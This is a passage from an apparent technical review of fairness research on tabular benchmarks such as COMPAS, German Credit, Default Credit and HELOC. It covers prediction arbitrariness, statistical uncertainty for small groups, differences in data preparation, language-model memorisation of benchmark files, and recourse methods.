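self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B−1))

The result is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they are evenly divided. A result of 0.7 means that about 18% of the models disagree with the rest.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. For people in this last group, their own records don't settle whether the model predicts that they will reoffend, because the prediction depends on which other defendants happened to be in the training data.

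Cooper and colleagues proposed that a model should make no prediction for people whose self-consistency is below a chosen level. At a level of 0.75, the share of people left without a prediction was as follows:

| | Logistic regression | Single decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 23% | 63% |
| German Credit | 21% | 65% |
| Default Credit | 2% | 58% |

More data helps a simple model a great deal but does little for a decision tree, whose whole structure can change when a few rows change. Whether decisions are arbitrary therefore depends on both the model and the dataset. A researcher who finds that decision trees make arbitrary decisions on German Credit can remove much of the problem by using logistic regression.

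*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) approaches the same problem from another direction. It considers all models whose accuracy is within a tolerance ε of the best one, and asks how likely a randomly chosen model from this set is to reverse a person's prediction. If p is the person's chance of the outcome, the probability of a reversal is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(C·|2p − 1|))

where C depends on the dataset and the tolerance. Someone with p = 0.5 gets either decision half the time, whatever C is. With C = 2, a value chosen here for illustration, someone with p = 0.9 faces a reversal about 17% of the time. This helps explain the COMPAS result, because the columns say so little about who will be arrested that many defendants have predicted chances near 50%.

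### Whether unfairness disappears on average

Cooper and colleagues also found that, after allowing for arbitrary predictions, most benchmark datasets were "close-to-fair" without any fairness method. On COMPAS, they report that logistic regression had average gaps between white and non-white defendants of 2.1 percentage points in false positive rates and 2.4 points in false negative rates. If these figures could be read as ordinary gaps in error rates, many papers would have been correcting disparities that arose by chance.

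The reported false positive and false negative rates must be shares of everyone in each group, because they add up to the group's total error rate. For non-white defendants, 14.7% and 18.3% make 33.0%. The usual false positive rate divides by only the number of people without a new arrest.

The tables contain enough to calculate the usual rates. Of all non-white defendants, the models flagged 30.6% correctly and 14.7% wrongly, for a total of 45.3%. They missed another 18.3% who were arrested again, so the base rate was 48.9% and the remaining 51.1% had no new arrest.

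| Logistic regression on COMPAS | Non-white | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, share of the whole group | 14.7% | 12.6% | 2.1 points |
| Wrongly cleared, share of the whole group | 18.3% | 20.7% | 2.4 points |
| Base rate | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 points |
| False positive rate, usual definition | 14.7 / 51.1 = 29% | 12.6 / 61.1 = 21% | 8 points |
| False negative rate, usual definition | 18.3 / 48.9 = 37% | 20.7 / 38.9 = 53% | 16 points |

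The gaps on COMPAS do not disappear, and they don't shrink much even when Cooper and colleagues combine the 101 models and withhold the inconsistent predictions. The same calculation then gives gaps of about 9 points in false positive rates and 21 points in false negative rates. The gap in selection rates, which doesn't depend on the disputed definition, grows from 14.5 to 18.7 points.

Cooper and colleagues report that fairness measures on German Credit are statistically equivalent for men and women. They were more careful with this dataset than most, using the corrected version and removing everyone whose code covers both sexes. But that left 690 people, including 92 women, of whom only 25 had bad loans. A typical test set would contain between five and eight of those 25. A comparison based on so few people will almost never show a significant difference, even if one exists.

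Many of the models on this dataset also predicted too poorly for their fairness to matter. Single random forests misclassified 26% of the women and 28% of the men, while approving everyone would have misclassified 27% and 28%. After the researchers combined the forests and withheld inconsistent predictions, the combined model approved 99.9% of the remaining women and 98.0% of the remaining men. These rates were bound to be nearly equal because the model approved almost everyone.

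Their evidence on individual predictions doesn't depend on any of this, because measuring self-consistency doesn't require labels or error rates. The finding that a quarter of COMPAS defendants could get either prediction is reason enough to distrust results from a single model.

### Intervals for very small groups

The standard error formula fails for tiny groups because it understates the uncertainty. If a model rejects both members of a group of two, the measured selection rate r is 0, so r(1−r)/n and the standard error are also 0, as if the group's rate were known exactly.

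Ferrara and colleagues found a case like this in Adult: two girls under 18 with race listed as "Other". The usual 95% interval for their gap in selection rates ran from −0.204 to −0.192. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test set, gave the same interval because the two girls had the same result, so every resample of them was identical.

They use a Bayesian method for small groups. They start by assuming that all selection rates are equally plausible, update this with the counts in the test set, and draw many possible pairs of rates from the result. The interval covers the middle 95% of the differences between the paired rates. For the two girls it runs from −0.190 to 0.488, which is reasonable because two people are too few to show how the model treats people like them. They use the ordinary formula once each group has at least 30 people with each prediction.

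The method also gives the smallest group size at which an audit is useful. Suppose a model rejects 90% of all applicants, and an auditor suspects that it rejects even more in one group. If the model treats the group like everyone else, the chance that it rejects all n members is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to 2.5% only at n = 35. A test at the usual 5% level allows 2.5% for each direction, so in a smaller group even rejecting every member would not be significant.

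Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a common practice that calls a model unfair if the gap exceeds 10 points. For one small group in COMPAS, the model counted as unfair under the fixed limit in roughly half of 20 random splits, while their test showed no significant violation in any of them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents the experiment again as evidence that the test is more robust. The test is more robust, but its consistency is only a modest advantage here, because a test will show no significant violation for any model if the group is small enough.

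Limits on ratios have the same weakness. American employment guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and many fairness papers use this rule. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* argues for replacing it with statistical tests. A 30% test set from German Credit contains about 11 foreign workers. A model that approves 70% of both foreign workers and everyone else will still appear to break the rule in about one test set in five, because it will approve six or fewer of the 11 that often.

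Tiny groups can also determine the result of a comparison between several groups. Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer on eight datasets or parts of datasets, including COMPAS with six racial groups, and measured the difference in selection rates between the most and least favoured groups. ProPublica's sample of 6,172 includes 11 Native American defendants, or about three in a 30% test set. If the model flags none or all three of them, they will probably be the most or least favoured group.

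The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points. In the other five, the result reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or chose the cutoffs on data not used to train the model. Most of the apparent failures may therefore have been measurement errors.

The tool also increased the gap in three of the four cases where it had started below 5 points. Narla concludes that practitioners should check how large a gap is before correcting it. This is sensible, but noise alone would tend to produce the same pattern. An unusually large measured gap is likely to be smaller when measured again, even without a correction, and an absolute gap near zero has almost no room to shrink. Some of Narla's datasets have tens of thousands of people, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

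### Why more splits don't add evidence about the population

A researcher might split German Credit 20 times, measure the gap in true positive rates each time and report the average. If the 20 results were independent, the uncertainty would fall from ±21 points to 21/√20, or about ±5. As calculated above, that precision requires about 770 bad loans in each group, but the file has only 109 in one group and 191 in the other.

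The results from the 20 test sets aren't independent because they come from the same people. Each test set contains 30% of the file, so each borrower appears in about six of them. If the bank's sample happened to include a few bad borrowers in one group who were unusually easy to spot, they will raise that group's true positive rate in every test set that includes them. Testing on 20 overlapping sets is therefore less precise than testing on 20 separate sets of borrowers.

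As the number of splits grows, the average settles on the value for these 1,000 borrowers, which may differ from the value for all the bank's borrowers. Testing each of the 300 bad loans once leaves an uncertainty of about ±12 points, which more splits cannot reduce.

Repeated splits are still useful because they show how misleading a single split could have been and average out the randomness in training. But the standard deviation of the results across splits, divided by the square root of the number of splits, does not measure the uncertainty about the population.

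Researchers make this mistake less visibly when they run significance tests across splits. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) uses ten random 70/30 splits and compares the results with a Mann–Whitney U test at the 5% level. The test assumes independent observations, but any two of the training sets share about 70% of their people, so the ten results are much more alike than results from ten new samples would be. A researcher could make almost any difference significant by running enough splits, because the test would eventually detect the slightest advantage on this particular file. Such a result supports a claim only about random splits of that file.

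### Which remedies help

Cross-validation makes better use of a small file than random splits do. It divides the rows into, say, ten parts and tests on each part in turn, so every person gets exactly one prediction from a model that was not trained on their data. In German Credit, the researcher can then compute the gap from all 300 bad loans, which reduces the uncertainty from ±21 points to about ±12. Cooper and colleagues warn that cross-validation with only a few models can be unreliable when predictions vary a lot, so it helps to repeat it with different divisions and report how much the result changes, although repetition does not reduce the uncertainty below about ±12 points.

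Confidence intervals are the easiest remedy, and every paper could include them. They would often show that a reported improvement is small relative to the uncertainty. For example, a method might reduce a gap on German Credit from 12 points to 4, with an uncertainty of ±21 points on both numbers. But overlapping intervals don't prove that the method had no effect. Both gaps are measured on the same people, so the change may be estimated more precisely than either gap.

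A paired test takes advantage of this. Suppose two HELOC models with accuracies of 73.8% and 73.2% are tested on the same 1,000 people. Treating the results as separate samples gives an uncertainty of about ±4 points. But suppose only one model is right for just 40 of those people, the first model for 23 and the second for 17. The difference of six people has a standard error of about √40, or 6.3 people, so the uncertainty is only ±1.2 points. This is still larger than the 0.6-point gap in accuracy, so the test can't establish which model is better.

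The same approach works for fairness gaps. Suppose that, on the test set with 33 bad loans in one group and 57 in the other, a fairness method stops flagging four bad loans in the first group and starts flagging three in the second. The gap changes by 4/33 + 3/57, or 17 points, because of seven people. This change is uncertain by about ±13 points, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the method moved the gap. But the original gap was uncertain by ±21 points, so the researcher cannot tell whether the method brought the true gap closer to zero or pushed it past zero in the other direction.

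*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) also criticises random test sets because they tend to share the biases of the training data, and proposes using propensity scores to choose the test people instead. Propensity score matching pairs members of the two groups who have similar features. This can be useful, but it measures something different from the usual fairness gap. It also drops people who have no match, which can make the test set from a small dataset even smaller.

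Pooling evidence from several datasets is the only one of these remedies that adds people. If a method reduces the gap on many unrelated datasets, chance becomes an unlikely explanation even when each result is weak. Fairness papers rarely use enough datasets for this. Suppose two methods are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning on any dataset. One or the other will win on all of them 25% of the time with three datasets, and 6% of the time with five. A method that beats its rival on all five therefore still misses the usual 5% significance level if the researcher counts only wins.

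Pooling the sizes of the gaps uses more information than counting wins, but each result then needs a weight. Weighting by precision gives German Credit almost no influence, because Default Credit would count about 25 times as much given the uncertainties in the table above. Researchers can calculate these weights only when papers publish the number of people behind each rate. Most papers publish only the rates, although a small table could hold the four counts for each group (correct and wrong flags, correct and wrong clearances) that anyone would need to calculate the intervals.

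## How the files are prepared, copied and reused

Publishing the counts for each group would also show readers which people a paper's data covered. Readers often have to guess, because "COMPAS" can mean any of at least five sets of defendants. Researchers also choose how to group people by race or age, and these choices can change a fairness gap more than the methods they are comparing. Because the files have been reused for years, methods can become tuned to these rows, and language models may have been trained on them, labels included.

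### One name, several files

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fairness methods on 6,172 COMPAS defendants. Asiaee and Aryan used 5,278 "after standard filtering". *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) used 5,050 defendants and seven features. The table shows which filters produced these and other counts.

| Dataset | Rows | What produces the count | Where it appears |
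|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7,214 | ProPublica's two-year rule | ProPublica's original file |
| COMPAS | 6,216 | The same file with Barenstein's cutoff date | Barenstein's corrected file |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | ProPublica's regression filter | AIF360's filters, mlr3fairness, Li and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | The regression filter, black and white defendants only | Asiaee and Aryan |
| COMPAS | 5,050 | Unclear | Angelozzi and Arcolezi |
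| German Credit | 1,000 | The whole file | UCI, OpenML |
| German Credit | 690 | Removal of the code that mixes women and single men | Cooper and colleagues |
| Default Credit | 30,000 | The whole file | UCI, OpenML, Fairlearn |
| Default Credit | 29,478 | Removal of 522 clients with "other" education or undocumented codes | *fairret* |
| Default Credit | 25,983 | Removal of 4,017 clients during cleaning | *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* |
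| HELOC | 10,459 | The whole file | FICO's release |
| HELOC | 9,871 | Removal of 588 blank rows | OpenML's "cleaned" version |

None of the known filters gives 5,050, but Angelozzi and Arcolezi published their code, so a reader can look there for the missing step. The HELOC entry for OpenML is inferred from the values OpenML lists, which rule out the code −9.

Barenstein's corrected file has 5,271 black and white defendants, only seven fewer than the 5,278 in the uncorrected sample. A reader who sees "about 5,300 defendants" in a paper therefore can't tell whether the base rate is right.

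### Choices that change a fairness gap

Even researchers who start from the same rows make several choices before they train a model:

- which groups to drop or merge
- where to divide people by age
- whether to treat codes as amounts or as categories, as with repayment status in Default Credit
- what to do about missing values
- whether the model can use the protected attribute.

Software influences some of these choices. COMPAS has six racial categories, but AIF360's fairness methods support only two groups, as Angelozzi and Arcolezi point out. Researchers have to drop people or merge categories to use these methods.

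ProPublica's two-year file has 3,963 people without a new arrest, and COMPAS flagged 1,282 of them. Subtracting the black and white defendants leaves 680 people of other races, of whom COMPAS flagged 128, or 19%. The false positive rates for three common comparisons follow.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white defendants | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 points |
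| Black defendants and everyone else | 44.8% | 22.0% | 22.8 points |
| Everyone else and white defendants | 37.7% | 23.5% | 14.2 points |

Merging everyone who isn't white into one group cuts the gap by a third, even though the scores and labels in each row stay the same. A reduction of that size would be a respectable result for a fairness method. Cooper and colleagues compared white with non-white defendants, so their gaps aren't directly comparable with those from papers that compare only black and white defendants.

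In German Credit, the difference in bad-loan rates between age groups also depends on how researchers define the groups. Borrowers aged 25 or under have a bad-loan rate 15 points higher than older borrowers. The difference falls to 11 points if people aged 26 to 59 are compared with everyone younger or older, and to less than 6 points if borrowers are split at age 40.

The effect of deleting rows with missing values depends on the file. On HELOC it deletes nothing, because missing values are recorded as negative codes. On ProPublica's full COMPAS file it would delete everyone without a new arrest, because the columns describing the new arrest are empty for them, so a researcher has to choose the columns first. Readers can't tell what was done if a paper mentions only "removing missing values".

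Leaving out the protected attribute does not necessarily remove the gap between groups. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) drops race and sex from the COMPAS inputs and then compares black and white defendants. The inputs still include age and prior offences, and age alone is enough to produce a gap as large as the one ProPublica found.

### How papers document their data

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Jan Simson, Alessandro Fabris and Christoph Kern measured how common these practices are. They examined 142 fairness papers published up to 2021 and recorded 280 uses of 36 tabular datasets.

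Of the 69 papers that used COMPAS, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct what they did with race. Researchers dropped some racial groups in 38 of them and merged groups in 20. Only one paper kept all six categories, and 53 ended up with just two groups.

Simson, Fabris and Kern object that dropping small groups makes it normal to leave minorities out of fairness research. The objection is fair, but the 11 Native American defendants in the usual COMPAS sample are too few to estimate a useful error rate. The three researchers acknowledge this and recommend reporting the uncertainty instead of dropping the groups. A researcher can also keep small groups in the training data and state that the test set has too few of their members to compare.

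Documentation was also poor. Of 262 experiments that predicted an outcome, half did not fully document which features the model used. Of these, 98 gave too little information and 34 required readers to guess. In 16% of the 262, readers could not reconstruct the label. Source code was available for 39% of the dataset uses. Some choices were documented but wrong. Ten of the 22 papers that used German Credit reported extracting the borrower's sex, which the file does not contain.

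Simson, Fabris and Kern tested whether preparation affects conclusions, using a Portuguese bank's marketing data. Nine papers had prepared the data in seven ways, which differed in the version of the file, the protected attribute and how people were grouped. The researchers trained 13 models on each preparation and ranked them, averaging over ten splits. The rankings by predictive performance were similar across preparations, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by fairness were almost unrelated, with an average of 0.04. One model was the second-fairest under one preparation and the second-least fair under another.

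This is strong evidence that a fairness ranking on one version is a poor guide to the ranking on another, but careless preparation is only part of the reason. Some versions use age as the protected attribute and others use job or marital status, and there is no reason to expect the model that is fairest by age to be fairest by marital status. Noise also lowers the correlation. Rankings by selection rate were more stable, which Simson, Fabris and Kern attribute to the larger number of people used to calculate those rates.

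Dataset use was similar in fairness papers from two 2023 conferences. COMPAS accounted for 8 of 64 dataset uses, German Credit for 4 and Default Credit for 2. The main newcomer was Folktables, a set of prediction tasks built from American census data, with 10 uses.

### Running every combination of choices

A researcher who doesn't know which preparation is best can repeat the analysis with each one. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis and adopted it after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) brought it to fairness research. The paper used American census data to predict who has public health insurance, and didn't test any of the four files here.

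They listed nine decisions, such as which features to leave out, how to group ages and incomes, which kind of model to train and where to set the cutoff. Each had two to five options, for a total of 61,440 combinations. They trained and evaluated a model for each combination.

Their fairness measure was the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the true or the false positive rate. Across the models, it ranged from 0 to 1, the widest range possible. The cutoff, the way the researchers balanced the train/test split (by outcome, race, both or neither), and the interaction between these two decisions explained 77% of this variation. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% and was only weakly related to fairness.

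Simson and colleagues then kept each model fixed and changed only its evaluation. They could compare all racial groups with each other or just white people with everyone else, keep small groups or leave them out, and test on everyone or on a subset such as one county. This gave 28 ways to evaluate the same predictions. For 95% of the models, the highest and lowest results were at least 0.9 apart. A company could therefore pick an evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fair, which they call "fairness hacking".

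These ranges are probably wide largely because some groups are tiny, as in Narla's tests. The smallest racial group here made up only 0.01% of the data. This would also explain why the splitting method mattered so much, since the split determines whether any members of such a group are in the test set. Results comparing black and white defendants on COMPAS would vary much less.

The method would still be useful there, and it takes little computation. The survey found eight ways of handling race in COMPAS papers. Combining these with three sets of rows (7,214, 6,216 or 6,172), two labels (two_year_recid or is_recid) and the choice of whether to include race as a feature gives 96 versions. A laptop can fit a logistic regression to each of them in minutes. For larger problems, Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important decisions.

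A fairness method that works on nearly all 96 versions deserves more trust than one tested on a single version. But the 96 versions, like repeated splits, add no evidence about how the method would perform on other defendants.

### When everyone tests on the same people

Choices about data do more damage when researchers see the results before settling on one. Suppose someone tries 20 settings of a fairness method on German Credit, and all 20 models have exactly equal true positive rates in the two groups being compared. Noise alone would give each an average measured gap of about 9 points on a 30% test set. If the 20 measurements were independent, the smallest would average less than 1 point. A paper that reported only that setting would seem to have found a nearly perfect method, when the setting made no difference. (In practice the measurements overlap, so the effect is smaller.)

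A whole field can also overfit to a dataset without anyone behaving badly. Researchers publish and build on the methods that did well on the 1,000 borrowers in German Credit, and drop the others. The surviving methods include some that merely suit this sample, along with some that are better in general.

A new random split doesn't solve this, because the people in one paper's test set were in another paper's training set. After three decades, researchers have already used every borrower in German Credit. A proper check would need new borrowers from the same bank, but the loans date from the 1970s and nobody is going to collect more from that period. The danger is smaller with Default Credit, because chance affects results less with 30,000 clients.

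### Whether language models have memorised the files

Much of the text that large language models learn from comes from the web, where people post copies of these files and notebooks that print their rows. A model that has memorised the labels can score well by recalling them instead of predicting them.

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tables. They showed the models the top of a file and asked for the next rows, or showed them rows from the middle and asked for the next row or just its first token (a short piece of text). They also hid one distinctive value in a row, such as a passenger's name in the Titanic dataset, and asked the models to fill it in. The models had memorised much of several popular datasets, including Titanic.

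The study included only one of the four files, HELOC, under the name FICO. Both models could give its column names and typical values, but no test showed that they had memorised its rows. Five open models showed no sign of memorising it either. Bordt and colleagues suggest that FICO's registration requirement may have kept the file out of the training data.

They then measured what memorisation does to accuracy. They gave the models 20 labelled examples, asked them to predict the outcomes of other rows, and repeated the test with the data in altered forms. GPT-4's results on a memorised table and on HELOC were as follows:

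| Form of the data | Titanic | HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original file | 96% | 67% |
| A few digits changed, names and ID numbers altered | 82% | 67% |
| Columns reworded, numbers rounded | 80% | 68% |
| Column names removed, numbers rescaled | 65% | 59% |

GPT-4's accuracy on the Titanic data fell by 14 points when a few digits were changed. That change shouldn't make survival harder to predict, so the drop strongly suggests that GPT-4 had been recalling passengers. The same change made no difference on HELOC. GPT-4 lost accuracy there only when it could no longer tell what the columns meant, which suggests it was relying on general knowledge, such as the fact that late payments are a bad sign.

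A positive result on these tests is close to proof of memorisation, but a negative result is only weak evidence against it, because a model may have memorised rows that the prompts fail to draw out. OpenML has offered a version of HELOC since 2023, so the result for GPT-4 may not hold for newer models.

In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) developed a more sensitive test and included Default Credit among the datasets they tested. They hid a fifth of the columns in a row and asked a model to choose the true values from five options. In a harder version, the model had to pick the real row from five candidates. They counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing, which on 200 questions means getting roughly 30% right instead of 20%. By this standard, five of the six open models, all except Mistral 7B,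 had prior knowledge of Default Credit.

Default Credit is a difficult file for this test because a model can work out some of the hidden values. Mei, the client described earlier, had a July bill of NT$689 and paid exactly NT$689 in August. A model that has never seen the file could guess the payment from the bill, and a wrong option drawn at random from other clients would look out of place. Silvestri and colleagues also compared the models with simple statistical guessers, but those use how common each value is and ignore links between columns. The models did not beat chance on a synthetic table, which is reassuring only if its columns were as closely related as those in Default Credit. I would treat the result as a reason for suspicion. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how much any published score is inflated.

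Neither study tested COMPAS or German Credit. COMPAS would suit the test that hides a distinctive value, since ProPublica's file contains names and dates of birth. A positive result would also be a privacy problem, because the model could then link a named person to a risk score.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes another check that researchers could run on either file. A researcher hides every row with one outcome, shows the model only the other rows, and asks it to label the hidden ones. Ordinary classifiers score zero because they have never seen the hidden label. A language model recovered the labels almost perfectly on two classic datasets, one on iris flowers and one on breast cancer. A high score on COMPAS would need careful interpretation, since a model could guess from general knowledge that people with 20 prior offences are the ones with a new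 arrest.

Unusually high accuracy is a simpler sign of memorization. Good models have stayed near 68% on COMPAS because its columns are so uninformative, so a language model that scored 85% would almost certainly have memorized defendants' records.

Developers can try to remove benchmark files from the training data, but copies are hard to find. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) found test rows in the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables. They warn that ordinary deduplication can miss records whose column names have changed. German Credit circulates in versions that use codes, numbers or words, so a search for one version would miss the others.

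### Language models on COMPAS and Default Credit

To test a language model on a table, researchers turn each row into text, such as "age is 34, prior offences is 2". They may add some labelled rows as examples, which is called in-context learning and does not change the model's weights.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with four ordinary types of classifier. They tried eight fairness methods on the language model and eight on the classifiers. When they applied a fairness method to the language model, they gave it 16 examples. The table shows averages over three random splits. Balanced accuracy counts both outcomes equally.

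| | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, selection gap by race | Default Credit, accuracy | Default Credit, balanced accuracy | Default Credit, selection gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 65% | 29 points | 81% | 63% | 2.1 points |
| Ordinary models with fairness methods | 64% | 12 points | 81% | 64% | 1.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 64% | 61 points | 78% | 56% | 8.7 points |
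| GPT-4o-mini with fairness methods | 59% | 39 points | 67% | 63% | 3.7 points |
| Same prediction for everyone | 54% | 0 points | 78% | 50% | 0 points |

The most worrying result is GPT-4o-mini's 61-point gap by race on COMPAS. Without examples, it was about as accurate as the ordinary models, but its gap was twice as large. It seems to have linked race, or features that go with race, to reoffending much more strongly than they are linked in the data. Its 64% accuracy does not suggest that it had memorised the labels.

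Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary methods are both fairer and better at prediction. The evidence is clear for fairness on COMPAS, but weaker for performance on Default Credit than the accuracy column suggests. On Default Credit, GPT-4o-mini with examples was 14 points less accurate than the ordinary models, and less accurate than a rule that predicts nobody defaults, yet its balanced accuracy almost matched that of the ordinary models. It flagged many more clients, so it caught more defaulters but also wrongly flagged more clients who did not default. A different cutoff might remove much of the accuracy gap.

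Tests of GPT-5 and three other stronger models used only Adult, the census file. Ordinary methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But even a much better model would do little better on COMPAS.

Earlier studies reported better fairness for language models, which Li and colleagues attribute to artificially balanced test sets. When they replaced a balanced test set with a random one on Adult, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled and the gap in true positive rates grew by half.

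The change in selection rates is expected, because a balanced set gives both groups the same base rate. But balancing shouldn't change true positive rates, so that increase is more likely due to noise. A random sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about 18 women with high incomes, compared with 128 in the balanced set. A balanced test set is therefore suitable for comparing error rates, but not for estimating selection rates, accuracy or positive predictive value. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses such a set for German Credit, with equal numbers of good and bad loans for each "sex".

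How the rows are written as text for a language model is another preparation choice. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave language models loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several text formats. Some formats improved predictions but widened the gaps between groups. Adding labelled examples improved performance by 5% to 60% compared with using none, but had no consistent effect on fairness. Papers that test language models therefore need to report the exact prompt, just as other papers need to report their filters.

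### Models trained only on synthetic tables

A tabular foundation model doesn't use text. Its developers train it on a very large number of tables. It then uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of the other rows in one pass, with no further training. If all the training tables are synthetic, the model can't have memorised COMPAS.

In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained a model called FairTFM on 300,000 synthetic tables. A randomly chosen column in each table served as the protected attribute. The model learned to predict the label and was penalised for retaining information about that column. A larger penalty reduces fairness gaps but also lowers accuracy.

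Besides 120 census tasks, they tested it on 12 tasks from six familiar benchmarks. One of these tasks uses COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, and two use German Credit, with age and "gender". Some averages over the 12 tasks follow. TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5 are foundation models with no fairness penalty.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 79.6% | 10.1 points |
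| TabPFNv2.5 | 79.3% | 9.7 points |
| Random forest | 78.6% | 10.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 78.4% | 9.9 points |
| FairTFM, moderate penalty | 75.2% | 4.9 points |
| FairTFM, largest penalty | 70.8% | 1.1 points |

Kenfack and colleagues describe the models without a penalty as the most accurate but the least fair. The averages support the claim about accuracy. However, these models' fairness gaps are practically the same as those of logistic regression and random forests, so on these tasks the extra accuracy came with no visible loss of fairness.

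FairTFM halves the gap, but its accuracy falls by about four points. The averages don't show whether it still predicts anything useful on COMPAS or German Credit, since giving everyone the same prediction would also close the gap.

Synthetic training also does not correct the faults in the files, because the model learns each task from the labelled rows it is given at the time. If those rows come from ProPublica's uncorrected file, it will learn a base rate of 45% and treat arrests as crimes, just as a logistic regression would. On German Credit, the "gender" gap it narrows is not a gap between women and men. Its developers can still choose a design because it does well on the usual benchmarks, so the model can be tuned to these files even if none of their rows were used in training.

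## Testing recourse methods on lending and recidivism data

Recourse researchers use the same datasets as fairness researchers, but they also need to know which features a rejected person can change, how much effort that takes, and whether the change would make the person a safer borrower. The datasets don't include this information, so researchers have to supply it themselves, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

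### Finding the cheapest change

Let x be a person's features and f(x) the model's predicted probability of a good outcome, with approval above 0.5. A recourse method looks for the change δ that solves

minimise cost(δ), subject to f(x + δ) > 0.5 and δ ∈ A(x)

where A(x) is the set of changes that the actionability constraints allow for this person.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu set out the recourse problem for linear classifiers in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019). A linear model multiplies each feature j by a weight w_j and adds the results, so changing the feature by δ_j changes the total by w_j·δ_j, whatever the other features are. The researcher states which values each feature may take, and an integer-programming solver (software that searches combinations of discrete options) finds the easiest combination of changes that reaches the cutoff. In *CARLA* (2021), Pawelczyk,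 Bielawski and colleagues applied the method to other models by fitting a linear approximation around each person, but a change that works on the approximation can fail on the model itself.

Papers usually report four scores:

- Validity is the share of people whom the model approves after the suggested change.
- Cost, or proximity, is the distance between the old and new features, often with each column rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
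- Sparsity is the number of features that change.
- Plausibility is how closely the new features resemble those of real people.

The formula for yNN differs between papers. Pawelczyk and colleagues use it to measure plausibility, as the share of a person's five nearest neighbours, after the change, whom the model also approves, so higher is better. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for the average distance to the nearest neighbours, so lower is better.

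The measured size of a recommended change also depends on how the researcher encodes the data. If a file has one yes-or-no column for each loan purpose, changing the purpose from a car to furniture switches one column off and another on. This counts as two changes and a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.41. Moving a numerical feature from its lowest value to its highest is a distance of only 1 when the feature is scaled from 0 to 1.

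### One HELOC applicant

Suppose Carol has never paid late and has four accounts with an average age of five years. She owes $7,500 on cards with total limits of $10,000, and a lender checked her credit report three months ago. Her bank uses the two approval rules that Hind and colleagues found in HELOC. The first rule allows card debt of up to 60% of her limits. Hers is 75%, but she meets the rule's other conditions. To meet the second rule, she would have to cut her card debt to 40% of her limits and go another 21 months without a lender checking her credit report.

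The smallest change is to pay off $1,500. It is valid, changes one feature, and has a size of 0.15 if the researcher rescales 0–100% to 0–1.

But a program that treats features as independent numbers only gives Carol the target of 60%, which she could also reach by opening a card with a $2,500 limit. She would then owe $7,500 on limits of $12,500, but her five accounts would have an average age of exactly four years, and the first rule requires more than four. The bank would reject her again, even though she had followed the advice.

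### What people can change in each file

| | Fixed, or already in the past | Changes only as time passes | Open to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race, sex, current charge, past offences | Age | Nothing before the decision |
| German Credit | Foreign-worker status, credit history | Age, time in job, time at address | Savings, checking account, guarantor, loan amount, duration and purpose |
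| Default Credit | Sex, bills and payments of past months | Age, and the monthly columns as new months replace old ones | Future payments |
| HELOC | Accounts that were ever late | Age of accounts, time since the last late payment or inquiry | Card debt, instalment debt, opening accounts |

COMPAS is the worst of the four for recourse. A defendant's past offences can't decrease, and he won't be noticeably older by the time the county decides on his release. Ahmed and colleagues hold age group, race and sex fixed but let criminal history change, so any recourse that follows their rules would require a defendant to change his past. On their linear model, one of the oldest methods, by Wachter and colleagues, has a validity of 100% and changes just one feature. These are excellent scores by the usual measures, even though the defendant can't make the change.

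Recourse methods are hard to test on HELOC because many of its columns describe the same accounts. The number of accounts ever 90 days late can't exceed the number ever 60 days late, and the average age of an applicant's accounts can't exceed the age of the oldest. The constraints on percentages are less obvious. If an applicant has paid late on 3 of her 20 accounts, 85% were never late. A recourse method may suggest raising this to 90%, which looks like a small change. She can't undo the late payments, so she would need ten new accounts, all paid on time, and those would lower her average account age and add to her recent inquiries.

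*Feature Responsiveness Scores* builds some of these links into its rules. If an applicant waits until her last late payment is more than a year old, her credit history also grows by a year. An account can't have a balance without counting as an account. (The summary table marks card debt as able only to rise, while the detailed rules let it only fall, which makes more sense.)

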